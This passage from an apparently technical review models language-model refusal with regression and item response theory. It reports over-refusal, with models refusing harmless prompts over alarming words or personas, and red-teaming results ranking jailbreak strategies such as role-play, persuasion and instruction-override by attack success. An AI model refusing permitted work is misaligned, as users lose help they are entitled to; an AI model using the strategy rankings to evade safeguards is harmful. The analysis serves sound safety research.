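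These rates include only refusals that the language model itself wrote. Anthropic's filter stopped some prompts before Opus 5 could finish an answer, including 18.6% of the harmful JailbreakBench requests. Counting these stopped prompts as refusals raises the steps for Opus 5 from 0.7 to 1.3 and from 4.1 to 4.6.

### Does refusal rise steadily with severity?

Researchers need prompts at several levels of severity to test whether refusal keeps rising as the harm gets worse, because just comparing harmless prompts with harmful ones can't show this.

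The 1,250 prompt-answer pairs of Hu and colleagues cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and are graded on four severity levels. Trained annotators wrote the prompts to fit the levels, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them with the content filter switched off. The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%.

Of the 447 pairs (36%) in which the prompt and answer were equally severe, 364 were harmless prompts with harmless answers. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 763 (89%) received a less severe answer, 83 an equally severe one and 8 a more severe one. Answers to sexual prompts stayed harmful most often, in 25% of cases, compared with 7% to 11% for the other three categories. In a further test on 600 public prompts, with GPT-5 grading instead of people, the share of harmful prompts that received a less severe answer ranged from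 79% for Grok 4 to 93% for gpt-oss-120b.

These results do not provide a feature weight for severity, because a language model can lower the severity without refusing. For example, one prompt at the highest level was only an insult, and GPT-5.1 replied with an offer to help. A search found only 19 answers in the dataset that began with a stock apology. The measure also favours severe prompts, since a level-3 prompt can fall by three levels and a level-1 prompt by only one.

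*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal directly, using 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. The prompts in a set share the same task but have different biological targets: a human protein with no safety concerns (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls (dual-use). Each language model answered every prompt five times, and three judges classified the answers.

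| | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | First step in logits | Second step in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 language models pooled | 20.0% | 33.6% | 41.8% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 3.1 | not finite |
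| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.1 | −0.5 |

On average, the 19 language models tested refused more as risk rose, and 18 of them refused more for dual-use than for benign targets. However, six refused less at some step up in risk, although several of these drops are small enough to be noise. Among the models with clear effects, only GPT-5.4 Mini had nearly equal increases in refusal at both steps. Grok 4.20's refusals rose mostly at the first step, while those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose only at the second. A single severity weight that treats the levels as evenly spaced would describe these three models badly, which supports giving each level its own indicator in the design matrix.

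The pooled steps are much smaller than those of most individual models in the table because the pool includes many models that refuse almost nothing at any level, and averaging such different models flattens the curve. Counting partial answers as refusals changes the pooled rates to 38.0%, 50.3% and 55.3%, and shrinks the total rise from 1.1 logits to 0.7.

Weidener and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression of refusal on risk level, type of task and whether Anthropic made the model, with random effects for language models and prompts. This is in effect an explanatory item response model, though they don't call it one. They used it to check the uncertainty around the Anthropic effect. The variance was 2.70 between language models and 0.85 between prompts. The prompt variance is a residual item variance, and it implies that 95% of prompts with the same risk level and task type lie within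 about 1.8 logits of their predicted difficulty. The coded features therefore leave a lot of the difference between prompts unexplained, even in this tightly controlled set.

The risk levels describe the research target, not the purpose of the request, and purpose can matter more. In a separate test, Weidener and colleagues used 15 requests involving the same kinds of dual-use target, but with an explicitly harmful goal and no legitimate one. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused these 96% of the time, compared with 17% for the ordinary dual-use prompts, a difference of 4.8 logits. However, three models still refused only about 1% of the time. GPT-5.4 Mini refused the explicitly harmful requests less often than the ordinary ones (11% compared with 42%), perhaps partly because this test identified refusals by matching phrases, which tends to miss hedged refusals.

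Wording may also explain part of the effect of risk level. The researchers checked that prompt length did not differ significantly between levels and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level. But the wording of their sample dual-use prompt could by itself signal danger, because the prompt describes its target as a toxin and a "select agent", the US legal term for the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins.

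In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and deliberately varied the wording. Experts with PhDs wrote 542 biology prompts in three risk groups: 249 about the most dangerous topics, 149 about research with notable potential for misuse and 144 that a language model should always answer. The prompts vary in directness, length, tone and framing, so that a language model cannot do well simply by refusing all prompts that contain alarming terms. This makes the set promising for estimating a severity weight, but an analyst would first have to code the wording, because the published metadata record the topic, the biological agent and the user's apparent skill but not directness or tone. *SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that reason before they answer, also grades its requests by level of risk.

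### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The classic way to study wording is to collect harmless prompts that look harmful. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts of ten types that each resemble an unsafe request in some way, like the earlier question about how to kill a stuck computer process. It also has 200 contrast prompts that resemble the safe ones but are unsafe. If a language model refuses only the contrast prompts, it can tell the two kinds apart. If it refuses both, it is probably responding to the resemblance.

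OR-Bench (Justin Cui and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea on a much larger scale, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. It includes a harder subset of 1,319 harmless prompts (OR-Bench-Hard) and a set of 655 harmful ones (OR-Bench Toxic). Cui and colleagues tested 32 language models from eight families and found that models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

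In Jordan's tests of August 2026, the six current commercial models refused almost none of XSTest's safe prompts (0.4% to 2.8%). They refused 6.2% (Opus 5) to 32.8% (Haiku 4.5) of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, and 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer benchmark of the same type. The OR-Bench-Hard figure for Opus 5 excludes another 17.4% of the prompts that Anthropic's filter blocked, so it would be much higher if those counted as refusals.

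Most XSTest prompts drew no refusal from any of the six models, so XSTest is no longer much use for estimating feature weights in such models. OR-Bench-Hard still has plenty of variation in refusals. But neither benchmark alone can provide a weight for alarming wording, because almost all of the harmless prompts have it. Estimating that weight requires the same request with and without the alarming word.

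### Replacing one word

*Which Words a Model Fears*, from November 2026, made this comparison in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers measured how far each word in a prompt shifts the model's internal state, just before it starts to reply, along a direction associated with refusal. In each prompt, they replaced the word that caused the strongest shift with a synonym that had no harmful association. As a control, they replaced a word that caused almost no shift. Each model answered every version ten times.

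The table shows how much the replacement lowered refusal, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench-Hard, the harmful ones from OR-Bench Toxic and the contrast prompts from XSTest.

| Language model | Refusal of harmless prompts before | Drop, harmless | Drop in logits, harmless | Drop, harmful | Drop, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.1% | 14.5 (11.0 to 18.1) | 0.8 | 15.7 (12.3 to 19.1) | 16.4 (5.4 to 27.8) |
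| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9% | 24.6 (20.3 to 28.8) | 1.0 | 19.5 (15.8 to 23.1) | 17.8 (7.5 to 28.3) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.9% | 27.8 (22.9 to 32.6) | 1.9 | 11.4 (8.4 to 14.3) | 24.2 (13.8 to 35.6) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7% | 23.2 (18.5 to 28.0) | 1.8 | 9.1 (6.6 to 11.8) | 21.4 (12.2 to 31.5) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.7% | 28.7 (23.6 to 34.0) | 1.7 | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) | 24.2 (13.5 to 35.8) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 5.2 (2.7 to 7.8) | 0.6 | 22.6 (18.9 to 26.5) | 30.8 (18.7 to 43.7) |
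| Gemma-4-E2B | 87.9% | 26.1 (21.0 to 31.4) | 1.5 | 12.4 (8.8 to 16.0) | 21.4 (9.7 to 33.9) |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1% | 20.4 (15.8 to 25.1) | 0.9 | 17.4 (14.0 to 21.0) | 25.8 (15.5 to 36.1) |

On harmless prompts, one alarming word therefore has a weight of about −0.6 to −1.9, before subtracting the effect of the control. Replacing the control word lowered refusal by only 1 to 5 points, or 0.1 to 0.5 logits. The researchers chose mostly prompts that most of the eight models refuse, so the effect is probably smaller for a typical harmless prompt. On the safe XSTest prompts, refusal dropped by only 1 to 13 points.

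For most of the models, the drop looks smaller on harmful prompts, but this may be an artefact of measuring it in percentage points. Qwen3.5-4B refused 98.6% of the full OR-Bench Toxic set, according to a different judge. If it refused about the same share of the tested prompts, its drop of 11.4 points is roughly 2.3 logits, which is at least as large as its drop on harmless prompts. In logits, then, there is no clear sign that wording matters less when the request is harmful.

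Although refusals fell, the share of answers to harmful prompts that a safety classifier labelled harmful rose by at most 4 percentage points. This result covers only 64% of the harmful prompts. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, no harmless-sounding synonym existed, so the wording could not be separated from the harm.

The biggest doubt about this experiment is whether the new word preserved the prompt's meaning. Two language models that had not helped write the substitutes judged whether each edited prompt still made the same request. For the harmless prompts in the table, one judge accepted 33% of the edits and the other 53%. For the harmful prompts, they accepted 58% and 71%. They accepted at least 81% of the control edits. Many of the replacements had therefore made both the wording and the request milder.

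The pairs that both judges accepted give a better estimate of the effect of wording alone. In these pairs, the effect ranges across models from 5 to 20 points on harmless prompts, down from 5–29, and from 1 to 10 points on harmful prompts, down from 8–23. So wording still matters when the meaning stays the same, but much of the original effect on harmful prompts seems to come from changes in meaning.

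Phrases have a similar problem, because deleting one often changes the request. In 57 harmless prompts, the strongest trigger for refusal was a short phrase, such as one that hinted at concealment. Deleting it lowered refusal by 4 to 50 points, depending on the language model. But the judges accepted only 7% to 13% of all such deletions as the same request, rightly, because a hint of concealment is evidence of the user's intent. These phrases belong under stated intent in the codebook described earlier, not under explicit wording.

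The researchers also took 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had sometimes answered and appended an unrelated word for something harmful. Refusal rose by 10 to 49 points, or 0.8 to 2.7 logits. The models may have treated the added word as related to the request, so this result doesn't prove that a single word can trigger refusal whatever the request. In a similar test of Qwen3.5-4B with harmless prompts, 98.6% of the refusals discussed the added word as part of the request.

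### Do language models respond to words or to harm?

Some of these findings could be explained by models reacting to alarming words rather than to harm. To separate the two, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested harmful requests in mild language and harmless requests in alarming language. The preregistered experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and 120 prompts for each of the four combinations of harm and wording. The model refused 100% of the harmful prompts without alarming words and 59% of the harmless prompts with them. A logistic regression gave coefficients of 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for alarming words, which correspond to feature weights of −5.12 and −2.20.

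The order of the two weights is more reliable than their sizes. If a language model refuses every harmful prompt, an ordinary regression on two yes-or-no features has no finite weight for harm, so the value of 5.12 must depend on how the researchers coded the features or constrained the fit. A 100% refusal rate also hides any effect of wording on the harmful prompts, because the rate can't go any higher.

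The OR-Bench sets allow a rougher comparison, since both contain alarming language but only one contains harmful requests. Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of the harmless set and 98.6% of the harmful one, a difference of 2.2 logits. Replacing one word in harmless prompts made a difference of 1.9 logits, so for this model wording matters almost as much as harm.

The commercial models in Jordan's tests separate the two much better. Their refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard were 3.7 to 5.5 logits lower than on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts come from different benchmarks, but the gap is far larger than for Qwen3.5-4B. Results from small open models may therefore overstate how much wording matters in the largest commercial ones.

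Even the small models evidently combine a word with its context before they start to reply. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, some safe and unsafe XSTest prompts shared the same most alarming word. Among these prompts, the internal measure ranked a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one between 94% and 99.8% of the time.

Jordan held the topic constant and changed what the user would receive. The test used 265 pairs, each made up of a language model and a request that it sometimes refused. All the requests were for usable material, such as instructions, code or a message to send, and none came from the benchmarks' harmful sets. Each request was rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the same model was given the new version four times. In 263 of the 265 cases, it never refused. Jordan calculates that if the rewriting had made no difference, chance alone would have produced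 about 29 cases with no refusals.

The change is too close to the ceiling to express in logits, but it shows that an alarming topic was not enough to cause these refusals. This supports the codebook's rule of judging severity by what a full answer could do. The rewriting may have removed some alarming words along with the request for usable material, so the experiment does not fully isolate severity.

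## How much do role-play, personas and other framings change refusal?

A framing changes the circumstances of a request more than what is requested. A prompt can set the request in a story, give the language model a character to play, describe the user or cite an authority. Companies that build products on a language model can do the same through the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the user's first message. No single weight fits all of these framings, because some make prompts much harder to refuse, others make them easier to refuse, and the same persona can raise refusal in one model and lower it in another.

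### A regression on 363 adversarial prompts

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) fitted the published model that comes closest to an explanatory item response model with role-play among its features. Twenty-six red-teamers (people who try to provoke harmful output so that developers can find weaknesses) wrote 363 scenarios in English, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Native speakers translated them into Mexican Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni answered every version in both languages, producing 5,808 responses. Nine native speakers of each language rated every response in that language from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5, giving 52,272 ratings.

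The regression predicts whether a rating is above 1. In simplified form it is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = language model + image + strategy + use of the image + harm category + prompt + rater

where P is the chance that a rater finds at least mild harm. The first five terms are fixed effects. The last two are crossed random effects: each prompt has a residual, and each rater can be strict or lenient. The full version also lets the weights of strategy, image use and harm category differ between the two languages. A 1 stands for harmful output, so a positive coefficient means that a prompt is harder to refuse, and the feature weights keep their sign.

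The red-teamers chose among six strategies, and the regression uses one of them, adding noise or distractions, as the baseline for the other five. Role-play had an odds ratio of 3.14 (+1.14 logits) for drawing a harmful answer, with a 95% credible interval from 1.54 to 6.04 (if the regression model is right, the true value lies in this range with 95% probability). Openly telling the language model to ignore its instructions had an odds ratio of 0.41 (0.18 to 0.91), or −0.89 logits. If a noise prompt had a 25% chance of drawing a harmful answer, an otherwise similar role-play prompt would have a 51% chance, and an open instruction to ignore the rules would have a 12% chance.

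These two odds ratios apply only to English, the reference language in the regression. The appendices give the contrasts for each language and the average across languages, converted here to logits. The English figures from the appendices differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate summary of the same model.

| Strategy, compared with adding noise | Prompts | English | Spanish | Both languages |
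|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 127 | 1.17 (0.43 to 1.80) | 0.38 (−0.37 to 1.05) | 0.77 (0.02 to 1.40) |
| Response priming | 39 | 0.74 (−0.07 to 1.51) | 0.16 (−0.67 to 0.93) | 0.44 (−0.35 to 1.22) |
| Persuasion | 62 | 0.55 (−0.21 to 1.39) | 0.02 (−0.80 to 0.80) | 0.29 (−0.53 to 1.05) |
| Refusal suppression | 54 | 0.24 (−0.56 to 1.00) | −0.26 (−1.10 to 0.49) | −0.01 (−0.80 to 0.75) |
| Ignoring instructions | 41 | −0.90 (−1.72 to −0.13) | −1.54 (−2.34 to −0.74) | −1.22 (−1.99 to −0.43) |

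Averaging over the languages reduces the role-play weight by a third, and in Spanish alone its interval includes zero. Ford and colleagues conclude that all five strategies work less well in Spanish. However, each strategy is compared with noise, so the contrasts would also shrink if noise worked better in Spanish. Role-play's advantage over ignoring instructions is almost the same in both languages, 2.03 logits in English and 1.89 in Spanish.

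The role-play weight of 1.14 is relative to noise, which is itself an attack strategy and was used in only 33 of the prompts. Because the set contains no plain requests, the weight doesn't measure how much harder a request becomes to refuse when it is put inside a role-play, which is what a role-play column in a design matrix normally represents. With both languages combined, role-play was credibly harder to refuse than noise, refusal suppression and ignoring instructions, but not credibly different from persuasion or response priming.

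Harm category made little difference. None of the contrasts between the three categories (illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour) was credible in either language or on average. The largest average difference, between disinformation and illegal activities, was 0.31 logits (interval −0.15 to 0.82). Severity was not coded. How the image was used mattered more. The odds of success were twice as high when harmful text appeared next to a harmless image as when it was embedded in the image (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.19 to 3.21).

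After accounting for all these features, the prompts' difficulty still varied with a standard deviation of 1.74 logits. A prompt one standard deviation harder to refuse than its features predict has 5.7 times the odds of drawing a harmful answer, which is a bigger change than switching from noise to role-play. A rough calculation from the averaged contrasts and the number of prompts per strategy gives a variance between strategies of about 0.4, compared with a residual item variance of 3.0. Strategy therefore explains only about a tenth of the variation in difficulty among these prompts.

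### Why the role-play weight may not be an effect of role-play

The red-teamers chose one strategy for each scenario, and no scenario appears with two. If they tended to use role-play for milder requests, or for ones that suit a story, the weight for role-play includes the effect of that difference. Prompts that openly tell a model to ignore its instructions may also differ from the others in more than their strategy. Ford and colleagues note that an earlier study, which used the same prompts on the previous generation of models, also found this strategy less effective. That suggests the result holds for more than four models, but any peculiarity of those 41 prompts would have affected both studies.

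The regression also models attack success rather than refusal. A response counts as a success for the attacker if a rater finds it even mildly harmful, and as a failure if the model refuses, misunderstands the request or gives a harmless answer. Role-play could therefore raise the success rate by making answers more lurid, without changing how often the models refuse. Raters marked which of the responses they scored 1 were outright refusals, and the data are public, so someone could easily refit the regression to refusal itself.

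The regression gives role-play the same weight for all four language models, and four models are too few to show how much that weight varies between them. The regression also has no term for the individual response, although nine people rated each one. If a response is unusually harmful for its prompt, all nine ratings reflect that, and the regression still treats them as independent evidence. This probably matters little for the strategy weights, because their uncertainty comes mostly from differences between prompts. But the intervals for differences between language models, and for changes in a strategy's effect between languages, are probably too narrow.

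*DeflectBench* crosses its 80 claims with its framings, so differences between framings can't be due to who chose them. The claims' average refusal rates ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%, or 0.6 logits, and the framings made a far larger difference. Some models refused nearly every direct request for an ad hominem argument, but when the request was framed as coaching, none of the four models refused more than 0.6% of the time. Political and manipulative framings led only two of the four to refuse.

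Even here, the framing changed more than just the setting. When the models wrote fallacies under the coaching framing, they labelled between 89% and 99% of them as fallacies. A labelled fallacy is teaching material, so the models may have been responding to a more benign request and not just to a different role.

### Personas that make harmless tasks easier to refuse

Role-play made prompts harder to refuse in the English data of Ford and colleagues, but *No for Some, Yes for Others* found the opposite for personas based on social groups. The study gave 16 open models three harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is. Each prompt asked the model how a member of one of 15 groups, such as a Christian or a disabled person, would classify the text. Each text appeared in ten random combinations of a group and one of nine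 phrasings.

The researchers fitted one logistic regression with the group, the task, the phrasing and the language model as predictors. Its coefficients, with signs reversed, give these feature weights:

| Feature | Compared with | Feature weight |
|---|---|---|
| Black person | atheist | −2.62 |
| White person | atheist | −2.18 |
| Transgender woman | atheist | −1.37 |
| Muslim | atheist | −1.31 |
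| Woman | atheist | −0.01 |
| Able-bodied person | atheist | +0.12 |
| Judging offensiveness | judging whether a sentence follows | −4.16 |
| Judging politeness | judging whether a sentence follows | −2.06 |

The task affects refusal more than any persona does. The study describes the effect of phrasing as relatively weak, but adding an instruction to answer only with the label made three versions of the question harder to refuse, by 1.48, 0.30 and 1.51 logits. The two larger effects exceed those of most personas.

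The weights above compare one group with another. The researchers also ran the offensiveness task without a persona to measure the effect of having one at all. Adding a persona raised Llama3-8B's refusal rate from about 9% to 23%, and Llama2-13B's from 75% to 87%. These increases correspond to drops in b of 1.1 and 0.8 logits, about as large as the English role-play weight but with the opposite sign. Gemma2-9B's rate rose from almost zero to 13%.

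The conflict with the role-play result is partly a matter of terminology. These prompts asked the models to predict how, say, a Black person would judge a text, not to play a character in a story. A model might refuse because the prediction requires generalising about a social group. In a codebook, this feature would be closer to sensitive wording than to role-play. The requests were also harmless, so the study measured over-refusal, whereas the red-teamers' prompts were all meant to produce harm.

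The regression gives each group one weight for all 16 models, which hides large differences between them. On the politeness and offensiveness tasks, the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models refused prompts about a Black person 48% of the time on average, and the Gemma 2 models 9%. Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for non-binary and transgender people. Several newer models, including Llama3.2-3B and both Qwen2.5 models, hardly refused at all, so the weights mostly describe a few older models. The regression also overstates their statistical significance because it has no random effect for the texts, each of which appeared ten times.

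### Personas that have opposite effects in different models

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) assigned personas through a system prompt that told the model to speak exactly like a certain person, such as a public figure, a historical dictator or "a good person". The user then asked for a statement about a social group, with requests ranging from something good about the group to something harmful. They ran every combination of 87 personas, 240 groups and six request templates three times, producing more than 1.4 million responses from four Chinese models.

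For each model, Liu and colleagues fitted separate logistic regressions of refusal on persona, social group and template. The simplest personas affected refusal very differently across models. The table shows whether each persona raised or lowered refusal compared with no persona.

| Persona | Qwen-Turbo | Ernie-4.5-Turbo | DeepSeek-V3 | Hunyuan-Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good person | down | down | up | down |
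| A normal person | down | down | up | down |
| Various bad people | down | down | up | up |

In Qwen-Turbo, the persona "a good person" reduced refusal more than the bad characters did. For that model, replacing the default role seems to matter more than whether the new role is good or bad. The detailed characters had no more consistent effects, mostly lowering refusal in Qwen-Turbo and Ernie but having weak effects in Hunyuan. In DeepSeek-V3, athletes raised refusal, while historical dictators lowered it or left it about the same.

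The template, by contrast, had similar effects in all four models. Asking for something bad, harmful or toxic raised refusal, and asking for something good lowered it. An explanatory model fitted to these data could reasonably give each template one weight for all four models, but it would need a random weight for persona, because persona's positive and negative effects would partly cancel in a fixed weight.

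Using separate regressions has little effect on the signs of the weights, because the design crosses every persona with every template and group. But it shrinks the weights, as does leaving out the prompt residual.

The way the study detected refusals may explain some of the disagreement between models. The researchers trained a classifier on Qwen's responses and used it for all four models, so it may miss some of the ways the others decline. They also counted a prompt as refused only if all three replies were refusals, which makes the result depend on the number of tries. In a separate test with ten repetitions, the refusal rate fell steadily, in Hunyuan's case from nearly 50% to a little over 30%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a weakening of the safeguards, but each request was independent, with no memory of earlier ones. If this test also required every reply so far to be a refusal,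 the rate would fall like this even if the models behaved the same each time.

The study also shows why measuring harm is a poor substitute for measuring refusal. Personas tended to make answers more toxic in all four models. The effect was strongest in DeepSeek-V3, where several of the same personas also raised refusal, so a persona could make that model refuse more often and still make its worst answers more toxic. A study that records only harmful output, like that of Ford and colleagues, could not separate these two effects.

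### Character traits that change individual decisions

An average shift in refusal can hide many individual changes that cancel out. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) measured both by sending the same requests to three small open models, with and without a trait in the system prompt. The traits were adversarial roles, ordinary professions and personality traits such as agreeableness. None explicitly told the model to ignore its rules.

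Cao reports how far the average trait moved the refusal rate in either direction, and the share of individual decisions that "flipped" between refusal and compliance. Cao did not fit a regression. The figures below are averages over four sets of harmful requests and four sets of harmless ones.

| Language model | Harmful: refused without a trait | Shift in rate | Flipped decisions | Harmless: refused without a trait | Shift in rate | Flipped decisions |
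|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.4% | 6.4 points | 12.4% | 14.0% | 6.9 points | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.9% | 4.5 points | 9.1% | 22.0% | 13.1 points | 21.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 77.0% | 12.7 points | 18.1% | 25.4% | 11.8 points | 20.3% |

If a trait moved every affected request in the same direction, its flip rate would equal its shift. Flip rates are up to twice as large as the shifts, which means that many traits made some requests easier to refuse and others harder. An LLTM with one weight per trait would capture only the shift. The remaining flips come partly from interactions between traits and requests and partly from noise. A flip rate of 9% may not be far above what repetition alone would produce, since it is within the range Larsen found at temperature zero.

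Some of the shifts are too large for that explanation. Gemma-4-E2B refused 99 of 100 direct malicious requests without a trait, and the average trait moved this rate by 13.7 points. The rate could rise by only one point, so nearly all of the shift must have been downward, to an average of about 85%. Qwen3.5-4B refused 8.5% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming words without a trait, and the average trait moved this rate by 14.6 points. The rate could fall by at most 8.5 points, so some traits must have raised it considerably. Ordinary professions and personality traits also changed refusal rates, not just adversarial roles.

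### Does a system prompt change the model or the request?

If a system prompt lowers the log-odds of refusal by half a logit on every request, an analyst can record this as a drop in the model's refusal propensity (θ) or as a rise in the difficulty of every prompt (b). Both give the same predictions, because the predictions depend only on θ − b. The two can be tested against each other only when the system prompt affects some requests more than others.

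Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether system prompts change refusal differently for safe and unsafe requests. They wrote system prompts with eight priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification, and gave 13 models the same requests under each. They used signal detection theory to separate a model's threshold for refusing from its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

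The priority in the system prompt mainly changed the models' threshold for refusing. It accounted for 28.6% of the variance in that threshold left unexplained by the other factors, compared with 8.0% for the models' ability to discriminate. All 13 models had a lower threshold when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. More specific instructions also made the models more willing to refuse but did not reliably improve their discrimination.

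The average threshold, in units of the normal curve, was 0.302 with the refusal prompts and 0.553 with the answering prompts. For a model with a typical discrimination of 2.4, that difference would reduce refusal of unsafe requests from 82% to 74% and of safe requests from 6.7% to 4.0%. These changes are 0.4 and 0.5 logits, similar enough that a single shift in θ would describe this pair of system prompts well.

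This need not conflict with the many flips that Cao found, because the two studies measured different things. A threshold calculated from group averages can move smoothly while individual requests within each group flip in both directions. The system prompts also differed, since Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote sober instructions about safety, while some of Cao's traits described characters that dislike rules. Neither study provides much evidence on the largest current models. Cao tested none of them, and Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each.

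### Statements about the user and appeals to authority

A prompt can also signal the user's identity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared sentences in which the user states a race or nationality with instructions written in African American or Singaporean English. Two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, completed 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. The analysis also closely resembles the explanatory model, because it used mixed-effects regressions that controlled for the difficulty of each prompt.

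Stating an identity increased refusal, particularly for users who said they were Black, while writing in dialect reduced it to nearly zero. Haq and Saldías attribute this to safety training that makes models react to explicit labels, which is plausible and fits the findings on alarming words. But the study represents each dialect with a single fixed sentence, which differs from the standard instruction in tone and content as well as grammar. Thousands of responses to that sentence can't show whether another sentence in the same dialect would have the same effect. Using several sentences per dialect, with a random effect for each sentence, would test this.

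*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when a prompt invoked a legal authority, even though this might suggest a legitimate purpose. The researchers took prompts from OR-Bench and from real judgments of the Swiss federal court, and compared responses to each prompt with and without a prefix that invoked a legal authority. On OR-Bench, refusals increased significantly in the Llama, Apertus and Gemma models, with each of the two authority prefixes and in all three languages.

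The statistical test was McNemar's, whose odds ratio is the number of prompts newly refused divided by the number no longer refused. Its logarithm is a paired estimate like the earlier one for role-play, so differences between the requests can't explain the result. But the test was one-sided, so it could detect only increases in refusal. The result also doesn't show whether the models reacted to the authority or to the mention of courts and crime that came with it. A neutral prefix of the same length that mentions a court but claims no authority would help separate the two.

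## Is harm domain a difference in difficulty or a separate disposition?

Suppose language models refuse cybercrime prompts less often than weapons prompts. One explanation is that cybercrime prompts are harder to refuse on a common scale, by the same number of logits for every model. Another is that readiness to refuse cybercrime prompts is a separate disposition, so a model can be strict about cybercrime without being strict about weapons.

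The average refusal rates cannot settle the matter, as this invented example shows.

| | Weapons prompt | Cybercrime prompt, if the domain only shifts difficulty | Cybercrime prompt, if the domain has its own disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 95% | 88% | 50% |
| Model H | 73% | 50% | 88% |
| Average | 84% | 69% | 69% |

The average refusal rate falls from 84% to 69% under both explanations. If the domain only shifts difficulty, Model G is stricter than Model H on both subjects, but if refusing cybercrime prompts is a separate disposition, the order reverses between subjects. Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires comparing many models across domains.

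### A domain weight that varies between models is an extra dimension

The two explanations are closer than they look. Let d_i be 1 for a cybercrime prompt and 0 for a weapons prompt, and let each language model j have its own weight for the domain, η_j = η + v_j. The Rasch equation becomes

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ_j − (b_i + d_i η_j)

where b_i is the prompt's difficulty apart from its domain. Written out for each kind of prompt, this is

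weapons: θ_j − b_i

cybercrime: (θ_j − v_j) − (b_i + η)

The cybercrime equation is an ordinary Rasch model with θ_j − v_j in place of θ_j. Letting the weight v_j vary freely between models is therefore equivalent to giving each model a second propensity. Conversely, any two propensities define a v_j as the difference between them.

In the table, θ is 2 for Model G and 0 for Model H, the weapons prompt has b = −1, and the average domain weight is 1. If the domain only shifts difficulty, both models have a weight of 1. If the domain involves a separate disposition, Model G has a weight of 3 and Model H has a weight of −1, so the cybercrime propensity is 0 for Model G and 2 for Model H.

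The exception is when v_j is an exact multiple of θ_j. The two propensities are then perfectly correlated, and cybercrime prompts merely have a different discrimination, as shown earlier for role-play.

The average weight, η, can be read as either difficulty or disposition, just as an analyst can record the average effect of a system prompt in either θ or b. "Cybercrime prompts are harder to refuse" and "models are on average less disposed to refuse cybercrime" mean the same thing here. Only the variation around the average can separate the two explanations.

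Rijmen and Briggs, in *Multiple person dimensions and latent item predictors*, likewise treat more than one random effect per respondent as multidimensionality. De Boeck and colleagues give the software versions, which for refusal would be

refusal ~ domain + (1 + domain | language_model) + (1 | prompt)

refusal ~ domain + (-1 + domain | language_model) + (1 | prompt)

The model in the upper line has one general propensity and a random weight for every domain except the reference. The model in the lower line has one propensity per domain. The two models fit the data equally well. With seven domains, each has seven variances and 21 correlations to estimate, whereas a one-dimensional model has only one variance. De Boeck and colleagues also warn that a second way of grouping the prompts, such as by framing, needs extra restrictions if it cuts across the first. A model with a separate propensity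 for every domain and another for every framing, all freely correlated, would have no unique solution.

The difference is one of degree, measured by the correlation between models' propensities to refuse in two harm domains. If both propensities have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the domain weight has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)) across models. If they are also jointly normally distributed, the probability that two randomly chosen models rank in opposite orders in the two domains is arccos(ρ)/π.

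| Correlation between propensities | Standard deviation of the domain weight, as a multiple of σ | Pairs of models that swap places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0.55 | 18% |
| 0.65 | 0.84 | 27% |
| 0.45 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 50% |

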